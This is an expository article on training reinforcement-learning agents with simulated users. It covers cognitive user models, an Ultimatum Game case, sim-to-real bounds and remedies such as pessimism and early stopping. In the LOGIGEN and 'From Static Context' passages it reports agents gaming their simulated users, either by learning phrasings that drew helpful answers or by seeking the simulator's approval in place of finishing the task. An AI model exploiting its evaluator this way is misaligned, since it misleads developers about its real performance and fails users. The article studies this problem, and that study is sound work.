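# Pre-training reinforcement-learning agents on simulated users: how errors in the user model reach the deployed agent

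## Why agents are trained on simulated users, and how it is done

Pre-training on simulated users prepares a learning program to work with people before it interacts with any. The program may be an app that decides when to send a reminder, a tutor that picks the next exercise, or an assistant that holds a conversation. It learns by trial and error, which usually takes more attempts than real people will tolerate. Developers therefore write a second program that imitates a user as closely as they can manage, and let the two interact thousands of times before real people use the first. Everything the first program has learned about people by then comes from a model of them, so some of it may be wrong.

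### An agent, and a person as its environment

These agents are trained with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes it as a class of methods for making decisions in sequence, in which an *agent* repeatedly acts on an *environment* and receives a response. In an app that reminds people to walk, for example, the app is the agent. The *state* is what the app knows when it makes a decision, such as the hour, the weather, and how many reminders it has sent this week. The *action* is sending a reminder or keeping quiet, and the *policy* is the rule the app uses to choose an action in each state. After each action, the app receives a *reward*, a number that represents how well things went, such as 1 if the user goes for a walk within the hour and 0 otherwise.

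Most algorithms share a cycle described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026): the agent observes the state, acts, then observes the next state and the reward. It uses the result to adjust its policy and repeats the cycle. The agent aims to maximize the sum of the rewards over the whole run, which can conflict with maximizing the next reward. For example, if a reminder gets the user out tonight but leads her to mute the app, the agent receives a reward of 1 and loses all later rewards. Many algorithms therefore try to estimate the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards.

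The environment of a reinforcement-learning agent is the board and the opponent in chess, but a person in a reminder app. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the interactive system as the agent and the user as the environment, and says that the user's response determines both the reward and the agent's next state. Unlike a chessboard, a user is bothered by the agent's repeated failures.

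### The cold start, and why records do not cure it

An agent that starts with no experience (a *cold start*) learns by trial and error, and its first actions are close to random. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), a study of an agent that adjusts visual feedback to support people's thinking, gives this as one reason for training in simulation, because early exploration on real users might make them perform very badly. Another reason is that real users supply data slowly. An app that makes three decisions a day gathers about 1,100 per user in a year.

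Zhang and colleagues list algorithms that shorten the learning process, some by pooling experience across similar users and others by carrying over knowledge from a different setting. These algorithms still learn from real people, though, and even a fast learner may annoy them while it learns. Training the agent on records of past behaviour is more tempting because it can be done without disturbing anyone.

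Records show what the old system did at each moment and what the person did next, but not what the person would have done had the system acted otherwise. If an app has always sent its reminders at six in the evening, its logs hold thousands of responses to a six o'clock reminder and none to one at eight in the morning. A worse problem arises if the app reminded only people who had stopped exercising. Reminders in the logs then go together with idleness, and an agent that doesn't correct for this will learn that reminders keep people at home. Zhang and colleagues, who call the missing part counterfactual information, faced an extreme case. Their large set of data about running held nothing about the circumstances in which people decided not to run or about the effects of notifications.

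A simulated user fills this gap. The developer can run the same evening twice, once with a reminder and once without, and get a response each time. When the records contain no comparable case, the response comes from the assumptions of the *user model*, the account of human behaviour that the simulator runs. An agent that has learned its first policy from simulated users has a *warm start*.

### What stands in for the person

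User models differ mostly in how much psychology goes into them. Zhang and colleagues review three families of *cognitive models*, which are explicit, computable accounts of how people perceive, remember, learn or choose.

Models of human reward learning assume that the user learns much as the agent does. In the simplest version, the user keeps an estimate V of how good an option is and, after each outcome r, moves V part of the way towards r. The new estimate is V + α(r − V), where α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the user learns. These models suit users who face the same choice repeatedly. They also complicate the agent's problem, because the agent and the user are adapting to each other.

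Evidence accumulation models treat a choice as a running tally of noisy evidence that stops when it reaches a threshold. The tally determines both the choice and how long it takes, so a researcher who records both can infer things that nobody observes directly, such as how cautious a person is or which option she favors beforehand.

Cognitive architectures model more of the user's cognition. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a general framework that simulates perception, attention and memory together. Researchers have used it to imitate drivers keeping their lane and people searching a menu. It is the natural candidate for simulating a user who is doing several things at once.

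A developer can also fit a neural network to recorded choices, without a theory of behaviour, so that it reproduces what people did in each situation. A workshop version of *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish, 2023) describes how Carroll and colleagues did this in 2019 for an environment based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Agents that had trained only with other agents played well with agents like themselves, but when paired with the fitted human model, they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with it. Nobandegani and colleagues still see an advantage in cognitive models, which include hypotheses about the causes of behaviour and so can simulate interventions and counterfactuals. Recorded choices don't show what people would have done in those cases, but the advantage is real only if the hypotheses are correct.

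The newest option is to instruct a language model to play the user. *UserRL* (2025) found that the choice of language model affects how good the agent becomes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises the possibility that such models match the results of well-known experiments because their training data describe those experiments.

### The proposal and its two caveats

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training on simulated data was not new in 2021. They proposed taking the user model from cognitive psychology, where researchers had spent decades building and testing such models, and using it to supply what the records lack. The developer writes the task as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and builds a simulator with some randomness, so that the same action does not always draw the same response. The agent learns an initial policy in the simulator and then uses it with real users.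 One of their projects trained an agent on simulated runners who receive exercise reminders. Another was a driving assistant meant to intervene only when the driver is distracted. For that project, ACT-R simulated a driver on a simple highway with distracting events, and they planned to test the resulting agent on people in a driving simulator.

Zhang and colleagues give two caveats, which cover most of what can go wrong with the method. By default, all these cognitive models describe how an average person behaves, and individual differences are harder to capture. A developer can measure the relevant quantities in each user and set the model's parameters to match, or let the agent keep learning after release. They add that an agent able to deal with an average user is already much better than a cold-start agent. That is plausible for many tasks, but they report no measurements to support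 it.

The other caveat is that the agent's effectiveness is, in their words, "bounded to the validity of the cognitive model used for its training". *Validity* here means how well the model matches real people in the situations that the agent will create. Nobody may have observed people in those situations yet, because no earlier system acted as the agent does. If the agent changes how users think and behave, the model also needs assumptions about that change. They advise using models with empirical support wherever possible and stating every untested assumption openly. They also see a benefit in testing the trained agent with real people, because the experiment tests the cognitive model too.

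### A worked example: splitting money

*Cognitive Models as Simulators* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish, 2022) gives a short example of the whole procedure. Its agent plays the Ultimatum Game, a standard bargaining experiment in economics and psychology. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; if not, both get nothing. Game theory predicts that a responder will accept any offer above zero, because something is better than nothing, but people often refuse offers below 30% of the sum.

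The agent plays the proposer, and a program plays the responder. The program comes from *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game* (Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz, 2020). It accepts an offer that seems better than what it expected. Its expectation is a distribution of possible amounts, and it samples only a few of them, often just one, before deciding. The same offer can therefore be accepted one time and refused another. Suppose the pot is 10 and the offer is 4. If the responder samples 5, the offer looks like a loss of 1 and the responder refuses. If it samples 3.50, the offer looks like a gain and the responder accepts.

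Mood affects how the responder values gains and losses. A gain of x is worth x^0.85, and a loss of x is worth −λx^0.95, where λ measures *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. With a single sample, λ cannot turn a gain into a loss, but it does affect which possibility is sampled. The chance of sampling a possibility with probability p and value u is proportional to p·√(|u|(1 + |u|)). A larger λ increases the size of u for losses, so the model samples them more often and the responder refuses more. Lizotte, Nobandegani and Shultz (2021), in *Emotions in Games*, set λ at 5 for disgust, 4 for anger, 3 for sadness, 2 for a neutral mood and 1 for happiness. They assumed these values rather than estimating them from people's choices. They argue that the order of the moods is enough to reproduce the direction of the experimental findings.

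The agent in the 2022 study can make eleven offers, from 0% to 100% of the pot in steps of 10%. It starts with no information about which offers the responder will accept, and learns by *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each option with a probability proportional to how likely it is to be the best, given the results so far. For each offer, the agent keeps two counts, S for acceptances and F for refusals, both starting at zero. Each trial then runs as follows.

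1. For each offer, the agent draws a random guess at the chance of acceptance from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. With no experience, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After nine acceptances and one refusal, the guesses cluster around 0.83.
2. It multiplies each guess by the utility of what it would keep if the responder accepted.
3. It makes the offer with the highest product.
4. The simulated responder accepts or refuses, and the agent adds one to S or F for that offer.

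Early on, the guesses vary widely, so the agent tries many offers, though it leans towards stingy ones because they let it keep more. As the counts grow, the guesses settle and the agent keeps returning to whichever offer pays best. The task has essentially no state, because the responder doesn't remember earlier offers and nothing the agent does changes it.

Nobandegani and colleagues trained ten agents against a neutral responder for 10,000 trials, and the agents learned to offer half. In runs of 100,000 trials, they learned to offer 60% to a responder in a negative mood and 40% to one in a positive mood. At ten seconds a game, each of these longer runs would have taken more than eleven days without a break with human responders, so simulation makes such training far more practical. The agents did not learn to recognise a mood, because each run held the mood fixed and the learning loop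 has no input for it. The study did not test any of the agents on people.

### Where the fairness comes from

The agent's reward counts only the money it keeps, although the paper describes the agent as learning about fairness. The agent offers half because responders refuse smaller offers too often, and it would offer less to a responder who refused less often.

If the simulated responder followed game theory and accepted any offer above zero, the agent would learn to offer 10%, the smallest positive amount on its list. The responder in Nobandegani and colleagues' 2020 paper accepts every offer above 45% of the pot when it draws one sample, and every offer above about 22% when it draws a hundred. Against the hundred-sample version, an offer of 30% always succeeds, so the agent would have no reason to offer as much as half. The 2020 responder also has no separate loss-aversion parameter,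 which amounts to setting λ at 1, the value the 2021 paper uses for happiness. The ordinary responder of the 2020 paper would therefore count as happy in the 2021 paper, and the agents in the 2022 study learned to offer happy responders less.

Real responders vary at least as much. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran the game in small-scale societies on several continents. The Ache of Paraguay refused none of 51 offers, including eight of 20% or less. Ache proposers still offered 51% on average, evidently for reasons other than fear of refusal. An agent trained on Ache responders would see no refusals, so it would learn to offer as little as it could. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation, people refused offers above half about as often as low ones, so raising an offer to 60% could make refusal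 more likely. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues that such groups are in effect playing different games under the same rules. The Machiguenga of Peru, for instance, saw a low offer as bad luck in the draw of roles and almost never refused it.

The 50% lesson holds for the populations that experimenters usually study. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, summarise several meta-analyses in which the refusal rate falls roughly in a straight line, from very high for the lowest offers to very low at half the pot. If the line runs from certain refusal at zero to none at half, a proposer who offers half keeps 50% of the pot on average, slightly more than the 48% kept by one who offers 40%.

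The lesson that the agent should offer 60% to people in a bad mood looks wrong. An agent that gives away 60% keeps at most 40%, so this offer beats an even split only if people in a bad mood refuse even splits at least one time in five (or a little more than one time in six, on the model's curved scale of utility). Liu, Chai and Yu (2016), in *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity*, showed participants disgusted, sad, angry, fearful or neutral faces before each offer. Across these conditions, people refused roughly even splits 3% of the time in one experiment and 1% in another. Negative faces did increase refusals of unfair offers, but only by three to five percentage points, and happy faces had no significant effect. A face on a screen is a weak way to put someone in a bad mood, and a film clip may do more, but its effect would have to be much larger to justify offering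 60%. Even if the order of moods that Lizotte and colleagues relied on is right, it may not help the agent, because the best offer depends on how large the effects are.

The responder model may also be wrong about why people refuse. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the Ultimatum Game with the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses her share but the proposer keeps his. Participants refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game and 6.5% in the impunity game. People seem to refuse in large part to deny the proposer money. The simulated responder's decision depends only on its own money and expectation, so given the same offer and expectation, it would refuse equally often in both games.

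## How an error in the user model becomes an error in the policy

An agent trained on simulated users can underperform in two ways after deployment. It may get less reward from real users than it got in simulation, and this difference is the *sim-to-real gap*. It may also get less reward than the best possible policy would get from the same users, and this difference is the *shortfall*. Developers can see the gap as soon as real results come in. The shortfall is the actual loss, but it is much harder to see because nobody knows how much reward the best policy would have got.

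### A gap and a shortfall in one bargain

The following example shows the difference between the two. The agent is the proposer in the Ultimatum Game, as in the study by Nobandegani and colleagues, but it chooses from only three offers and the acceptance rates are made up.

| Offer | Simulated acceptance | Share the agent expects | Real acceptance | Share the agent would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
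| 30% | 0.55 | 0.385 | 0.55 | 0.385 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.65 | 0.390 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.475 |

The agent learns to offer 40% of the pot because the user model predicts that it will keep an average of 0.48 of the pot per game. Real people refuse that offer more often than simulated ones, so the agent keeps 0.39, which is 0.09 less than predicted. It would have kept 0.475 by offering half, so choosing the 40% offer loses it 0.085. The two differences are close because the user model's prediction for the even split was correct and only 0.005 below its prediction for the 40% offer.

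There can be a shortfall even when there is no gap between expected and real earnings. Suppose the model is right about offers of 40% and 50%, but real people accept 30% three times in four. The agent still offers 40% and earns the 0.48 it expected, so the gap is zero. An offer of 30% would have earned 0.525, so the shortfall is 0.045. A developer who checked the agent's real earnings against the simulator would find that they matched and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

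Some errors in the user model don't lead the agent to a worse offer. If real people accepted the 30% offer only one time in five, the model would be wrong about that offer by 35 percentage points, the largest error in any case here. But the agent never makes that offer, and shouldn't, so it loses nothing. The model can even be wrong about every offer without causing a loss. If people accepted the three offers with probability 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80, the agent would earn 0.28, 0.42 or 0.40. The simulated rates would all be 10 to 15 points too high, yet 40% would still be the best offer. Although the agent would earn 0.06 less than it expected, there would be no shortfall because no other offer would earn more.

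### Is the agent only as good as the model?

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the validity of the cognitive model limits how effective the agent can be. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) similarly wrote in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* that when companies calibrate a simulator to past sales, the policy is only as good as the simulator's description of the present system.

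The agent needs only a user model that ranks the best action first, which even a crude model may do. If the model ranks another action first, the loss depends on how much worse that action is. This can happen even when the model's average accuracy is excellent, because the model may be wrong about the one action the agent ends up taking.

An agent may also do much worse with new users because they are harder to serve, so a large gap doesn't show that a better user model would have produced a better agent. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to handle customers' requests, with another language model playing the customer. They garbled some customers' replies by replacing each sentence, with probability 0.4, with a note that it was inaudible. An agent trained on clear customers completed 53.9% of retail tasks with clear customers and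 41.2% with garbled ones, a drop of 12.7 points. An agent trained by the same method on garbled customers completed 39.2% of the tasks with garbled customers. On a set of booking tasks, the agent trained on clear customers fell from 85.5% to 74.6% when the customers were garbled, and the one trained on garbled customers reached 74.8% with them. Most of the gap seems to reflect the fact that garbled customers are harder to serve.

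Some shortfall remained on the booking tasks. Bao and colleagues also devised a learning method that gives credit to individual turns of a conversation instead of treating the whole conversation as one success or failure. With this method, an agent trained on garbled customers completed 81.5% of the tasks, about seven points more than without it. That gain is slightly larger than the 6.1-point spread they found between three runs of a single configuration. If the improvement is real, much of the loss came from the learning algorithm, and correcting the user model alone would not have recovered it. The comparison was possible because both kinds of customer were simulated. A developer usually can't train a second agent on real people to see what the first one missed.

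The claim also applies only to a policy that gets no further training after the simulator. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, for a class of tasks with a simple underlying structure, a simulator too inaccurate to produce a good policy can still teach an agent how to explore. The agent then learns the task in the real world, with exponentially fewer trials than without the simulator. Exploration is the part that burdens real users, though, so this result is less reassuring for a reminder app than for a robot arm.

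### How large the loss can be

The bargaining agent makes one decision and the game ends. In a task with many steps, a wrong prediction about one response also affects every situation that follows. The *simulation lemma* bounds the total effect. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved it for an agent that builds a model from its own experience, to work out how often the agent must try each action before it can rely on the model. That version compares the probabilities of individual transitions over a limited number of steps. A later version compares whole distributions and is easier to work with. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sets out this later version and then improves on it.

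Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let each step of delay multiply a reward's weight by g, the *discount factor*. An agent's total weighted reward is then at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 10 when g = 0.9.

The user model's reward for a state and action may differ from the real one by up to e_R. Its next-state probabilities may differ from the real ones by up to e_P in *total variation*, which is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If simulated users mute an app after 2% of reminders and real users after 7%, and they behave alike otherwise, the total variation is 0.05.

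For any fixed policy, let V(s) be its value with real users, starting from state s, and let W(s) be its value with simulated users. Each is the expected reward now plus g times the expected value of the next state, so V(s) and W(s) can differ for three reasons.

1. The immediate rewards differ, by at most e_R.
2. The user may move to a different next state. Moving a share e_P of the probability changes the expected value by at most e_P/(1 − g), because no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − g). The delay of one step reduces this to g·e_P/(1 − g).
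3. Even when the next state is the same, its real and simulated values may differ. If D is the largest such difference over all states, this adds at most g·D.

The largest difference therefore satisfies D ≤ e_R + g·e_P/(1 − g) + g·D. Taking g·D from both sides and dividing by 1 − g gives the lemma:

D ≤ e_R/(1 − g) + g·e_P/(1 − g)²

This limits how much worse the simulator's best policy can be with real users than the policy that is best for them. Moving from simulated to real users can lower the value of the first policy by at most D and raise the value of the second by at most D. The first was at least as good in the simulator, so its shortfall with real users is at most 2D. In the bargaining example, moving to real people lowered the value of the 40% offer by 0.09 and left that of the even split unchanged. The 40% offer had led by 0.005 in the simulator, so its shortfall with real people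 is 0.085. The 2D limit applies to the agent if training found the simulator's best policy. If it didn't, the limit increases by the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of that policy in the simulator.

With g = 0.9, e_P = 0.05 and no error in the rewards, the gap is at most 4.5 and the shortfall at most 9, on a scale of 10. The bound on the shortfall is of little use here because it allows the agent to lose nine tenths of the maximum.

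The bound is loose partly because its derivation counts the full 5% again at every step, even for users whose simulated and real paths have already separated. Lobel and Parr track the probability that the simulated and real paths still share and obtain the exact worst-case gap, 1/(1 − g) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − g(1 − e_P)). Here it is 3.1, which lowers the limit on the shortfall to 6.2. They also construct a case in which the gap reaches this bound, and the case can be adapted to reminders. In this version, simulated users respond to every reminder and never mute the app. Real users respond just as well, except that after each reminder 5% of those who remain mute the app for good. The agent's expected total reward is 10 in simulation but 6.9 with real users. A small error about a single response can therefore leave the real reward nearly a third below the predicted one if that response is permanent.

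The lemma is most useful for comparing kinds of error. An error of 0.05 in every reward changes the value by at most 0.5, while the same error in what happens next can change it by up to 4.5 under the simple bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that reward errors are much less serious than transition errors. The developer of a reminder app should therefore worry more about whether the simulated user quits, or stops noticing reminders, than about the exact chance of a walk tonight. The lemma's guarantees also weaken quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With g = 0.99, the simple bound is 495 on a scale of 100, and even the exact bound is 83.

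The lemma can't predict the loss of a particular agent. e_P is the largest error over all states and actions, including states the agent will never reach and actions that appear in no record, so in practice nobody can measure it. A low error on recorded choices is much easier to achieve, and it doesn't show that e_P is low. The lemma also assumes that the errors fall where they do the most harm. This would be far too pessimistic if errors fell at random, but training leads the agent toward some errors more than others.

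### Why the chosen action looks too good

When an agent chooses among ten equally good actions by taking the one with the highest estimated value, it usually picks one that the user model overestimates, even if the model is unbiased. If the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen action looks about 0.15 better than it is, on average. With a hundred such actions, it would look about 0.25 better.

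In this example the agent loses nothing, because every action is equally good, but the results are worse than the developer was led to expect. When some estimates are less reliable than others, choosing the highest estimate can lead the agent to pick a worse action because data on it are scarce. Suppose, in another invented example, that nine reminder schedules are each worth 0.50 and that plentiful records have pinned down their values exactly. A tenth schedule is worth only 0.40, and it has so few records that the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent will choose the tenth schedule whenever that error exceeds 0.10, which happens about 31% of the time. In those cases the estimate averages 0.63, but the schedule's true value is still 0.40.

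A reinforcement-learning agent searches through far more than ten candidates. An app that decides each evening whether to send a reminder has 1,024 possible schedules over ten evenings. The figures above do not carry over exactly, because the schedules share most of their evenings and so their errors are not independent. Still, a thorough search is more likely than a developer's comparison of four or five sensible schedules to find one whose errors all happen to make it look better than it is. Optimising more thoroughly against the user model can therefore produce a policy that works less well with real users.

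When the user model overestimates an action, the agent takes it and real people's responses reveal the error. When the model underestimates an action, the agent may never try it, so no response corrects the estimate. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a store that keeps placing its old orders and keeps selling out. The retailer learns that everything in stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand for the untried larger orders keeps drifting upwards, the store loses more each period, and they prove that the total loss grows with the square of the time the system runs. Refitting the simulator to the store's own sales does not help, because those sales contain no outcome of a larger order. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) similarly argues that overestimating a new policy may be less of a problem in the long run than underestimating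 it, because an overestimated policy goes on to a live test that reveals its true value. The test can expose users to bad recommendations, which is reasonable when a bad recommendation wastes a few seconds, but much less so when the agent advises patients.

### Situations that nobody has recorded

The agent also creates the situations it later has to act in. For example, an app's logs might contain at most one reminder a day. If a user model fitted to them slightly overestimates how well users respond to a second daily reminder, the agent starts to send two. After a week, the simulated user has received fourteen reminders, so the model has to extrapolate from real users who received at most seven. If that extrapolation is also slightly too optimistic, the agent tries a third daily reminder, which moves the simulated user even further from anyone in the logs.

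Lobel and Parr's calculation shows how quickly the error can grow. If the model is wrong by at most 5% at each step, the probability distributions for simulated and real users overlap by at least 95% after one step, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty. These are worst cases, and errors may cancel. But the calculation assumes that the error never exceeds 5%, which is doubtful in unfamiliar situations.

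More data gives only limited help, because even a large log can omit most of the possible actions. *RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides logs from a shop inside a popular game, where each page shows nine items. The logs hold about 1.7 million sessions, but there are more than 10¹⁷ valid pages. Any policy that arranges pages in a new way will soon reach combinations that are missing from the logs. The paper calls the resulting problem *extrapolation error*, in which a model assigns unrealistic values to states and actions it has never seen. The logs include sessions from before and after the shop switched to a reinforcement-learning agent, so that researchers can fit a model to the earlier sessions and test it on the later ones. Average reward per session rose from 83.2 before the switch to 102.0 after it, but this was not a controlled comparison, so other changes may explain part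 of the rise.

User models that imitate conversations have the same weakness. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) finds that simulators fitted to logs give distorted and less varied responses when the agent's policy changes, and sometimes break down. One of its remedies is to give the user model a description of the agent it is talking to. The model can then learn how people's behaviour depends on the agent, if the logs come from sufficiently varied agents.

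### Keeping the policy near the records: Virtual Taobao

If errors grow with the distance from the data, one remedy is to keep the agent close to what earlier systems did. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* supports this with a second version of the simulation lemma, whose bound has one term for the fitted model's error and another for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. A developer can't reduce the model's error while training the agent, but can limit the difference between the policies.

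The best-known early attempt with real customers is *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018), which simulates shoppers on Alibaba's retail site Taobao to train the search engine that selects which goods to show. One neural network generates customers and their search requests, and another determines whether each customer buys, turns the page or leaves. A third network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell simulated interactions from recorded ones, while the simulated customers learn to behave so that it can't tell the difference. The simulator also learns to imitate the search engine during this training, so that the simulated customers can respond to more than one fixed engine.

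Shi and colleagues ran a random ranking policy on part of the live site and collected about 400 million records from it. Because the rankings were random, the effects of a ranking could be separated from the reasons for choosing it. Most developers have no such records, and to collect them a company must show some real customers random results, which is the kind of live experiment that simulation is supposed to avoid.

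Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator behaved more like the real site when the new policy resembled the old one, but such a policy brings little improvement. A powerful learning algorithm easily found policies that were very different from the old one and did well in the simulator but poorly on the real site.

Their compromise was a penalty on unusually large actions. The engine's action is a list of numbers that determines the ranking, and in most of the records the overall size of this list, written ‖a‖, was small. They replaced the reward r with

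r / (1 + ρ·max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

and set ρ to 1 and μ to 0.01. A purchase is worth the full reward of 1 if the action's size is at most 0.01, and half as much if its size is 1.01. Size is only a rough substitute for distance from the records, since a small action can also be unlike anything in them. Shi and colleagues used it because a company often can't reconstruct the policy that produced its logs.

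On the live site, the policy trained with the penalty consistently produced more sales than the policy trained without it, both in number of goods and in value. Because only the training differed, this is direct evidence that the unconstrained policy fell short of achievable sales by at least the difference between the two.

Shi and colleagues also compared the constrained policy with two policies trained on the same records by ordinary supervised learning. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages the constrained policy produced, against 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two, and revenue rose by more than 2%. So an agent trained only on simulated customers did better with real ones than policies trained directly on the records. Nobody knows how much better the best possible policy would have done.

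Another of their tests is weaker evidence. They trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's data and ran it in simulators built from data a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over random rankings shrank, and it shrank faster when they had built the simulators by copying customers' recorded choices one at a time. After a month, the policy trained in that kind of simulator did worse than random rankings. No real customers took part, so the result depends on the later simulators being accurate.

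*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) uses a discriminator to compare simulated sessions with real ones while the policy is training, and uses the comparison to correct the user model's bias. A discriminator can detect sessions that look unlike the records, but it can't verify that people would respond as simulated to a recommendation that nobody has yet made.

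### Penalising disagreement between models

A limit on distance treats all unfamiliar actions alike, although a model may predict some of them well. An alternative is to fit several user models to the same data, each from a different random sample or starting point, and lower the reward of an action when their predictions disagree. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, each extrapolates differently. Parikh and colleagues describe this general sort of *pessimism* as the way agents that learn from fixed records control extrapolation.

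In the bargaining example, suppose five models predict that people accept an offer of 40% with probability 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. Their average is 0.80, as before, so the agent expects to keep 0.48. For an even split they predict 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, so the agent expects to keep 0.475. The standard deviation of the expected share across the models is about 0.07 for the 40% offer and less than 0.01 for the even split. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each expected share, the 40% offer scores 0.41 and the even split 0.47. The agent now offers half, and the shortfall of 0.085 disappears.

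Disagreement between user models shows where the data are thin, but it doesn't reveal an assumption that all the models share. For example, the simulated responder of Nobandegani and colleagues leaves out the wish to deny the proposer money. Five versions with different parameters would all omit this motive, and the disagreement penalty would be close to zero. The risk is greater for cognitive models than for flexible networks, because a theory of behaviour constrains the predictions even where there are no data.

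Pessimism can also keep the agent from choosing the best action when the user model underestimates it. In the earlier variant where people accepted a 30% offer three times in four, the model already underestimated the best offer, and a penalty for uncertainty would lower that estimate further. The right amount of caution depends on whether a harmful action is worse than a missed opportunity, which the developer has to judge because a user model can't determine it.

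### Stopping before the agent exploits the simulator

The remaining remedy is to stop training early. An agent tends to learn broad patterns first and the peculiarities of its simulator later, so further training may eventually make it worse with users other than the simulated ones. It is hard to tell when this begins, because the training reward keeps rising or stays high.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained a language-model agent to handle service requests, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the customer. In one run, the simulated customer had a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a language model's wording more predictable. The agent's reward rose quickly, and its score in tests with the same simulated customer stayed high until the end of training. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then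 dropped sharply. The agent had apparently learned phrasings that drew helpful answers from the simulated customer it trained with.

A developer who looked only at the training simulator would have had no reason to stop training. By periodically testing the agent on a different user model, the developer could have stopped near the peak. That model must be kept out of training. Even then, repeatedly using it to choose when to stop will somewhat inflate the agent's scores on it, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

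Making the simulated customer less predictable also helped. In a second run with a higher temperature, the agent earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's. The higher temperature adds only mild variety, because it changes the customer's wording but not its needs or habits. *LOGIGEN* suggests using several language models, interruptions and a wider range of personalities.

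Some exploits are easier to foresee. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), language models that play users tend to agree with the agent even when it is wrong, and training can teach the agent to seek this approval instead of completing the task. The paper proposes training the simulator as well, so that it behaves more like real users. *MIMESIS* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. It trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic user behaviour. Across eight environments, agents that practised with this simulator did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, and this held for all nine user models that the agents had not trained with.

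The unfamiliar users in *LOGIGEN* and *MIMESIS* were also simulated. If an agent's score drops when another model plays the user, the agent has learned something too specific to the simulated user it trained with. A steady score is less informative because language models may share tendencies, such as agreeing too readily. An agent that exploits a shared tendency would pass all these tests and still fail with people.

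## Listing what the simulated user assumes: exercise reminders as a worked case

Testing an agent on a second simulated user can't reveal an assumption that both users share. A developer can find many such assumptions by reading the user model and listing everything it assumes. This needs no data and no real users, so it makes sense to do before any training.

The list works best as a table with one row per assumption. Each row contains the assumption in plain words, its basis (data, theory or a guess), and an observation that would refute it. If nobody can think of such an observation, the assumption is too vague. A theory often supports the direction of an effect but not its size, so the two need separate entries. The table should also include effects the model leaves out, because leaving one out amounts to assuming it is zero.

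The exercise-reminder project in Zhang and colleagues' proposal is a good case to practise on because its user model is small enough to list almost completely, and a related policy later ran on real phones.

### How the simulated runner decides

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, trained an agent that decides every hour from 8:00 to 20:00 whether to send a reminder to go running. It can send at most 14 reminders a week. The simulated user decides whether to run in two steps. Running first has to come to mind, and then the user chooses between it and whatever else they could be doing.

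*Memory* represents how easily running comes to mind. It jumps to its maximum when a reminder arrives, then decays exponentially until the next one. The retention rate is 0.8. If that rate is hourly, memory falls to 51% of its maximum after three hours, 33% after five and 7% after twelve.

The *urge* to run drops after a run, because the body has to recover and the runner has satisfied the goal for now. It then rises by 0.05 per step, so it takes 20 steps to go from zero to its maximum. That is less than a day if every hour counts as a step, and less than two days if only the app's daytime hours count.

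*Context* covers the hour, weekday, temperature, weather, wind and humidity, and it comes from two sets of records. About 406,000 runs by over 10,000 Dutch users of a fitness app show the conditions in which people started running. About 439,000 hourly weather records show how common those conditions were anyway. The chance that the simulated user runs in a given hour is

P(context | run) / P(context) × P(run | urge, memory)

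The ratio on the left measures how popular the conditions are for running. To use invented numbers, if 20% of runs start on Sundays, which make up 14% of the week, the ratio for Sunday is 1.4. If it rains 10% of the time but only 5% of runs start in the rain, the ratio for rain is 0.5. Bayes' rule would multiply the ratio by how often people run on average, but the simulator multiplies it by the chance of a run that follows from urge and memory.

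The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the user runs before the next hourly decision, whether or not it has just sent a reminder. The discount factor is 1, so a run five hours after a reminder counts as much towards the week's total as a run immediately after it.

### The table

In slides for a May 2021 talk, Wang, Zhang and colleagues labelled the context part of the formula as learned from historical data and the rest as defined by psychological theories. The table below divides the model into smaller parts.

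| What the model assumes | What it rests on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
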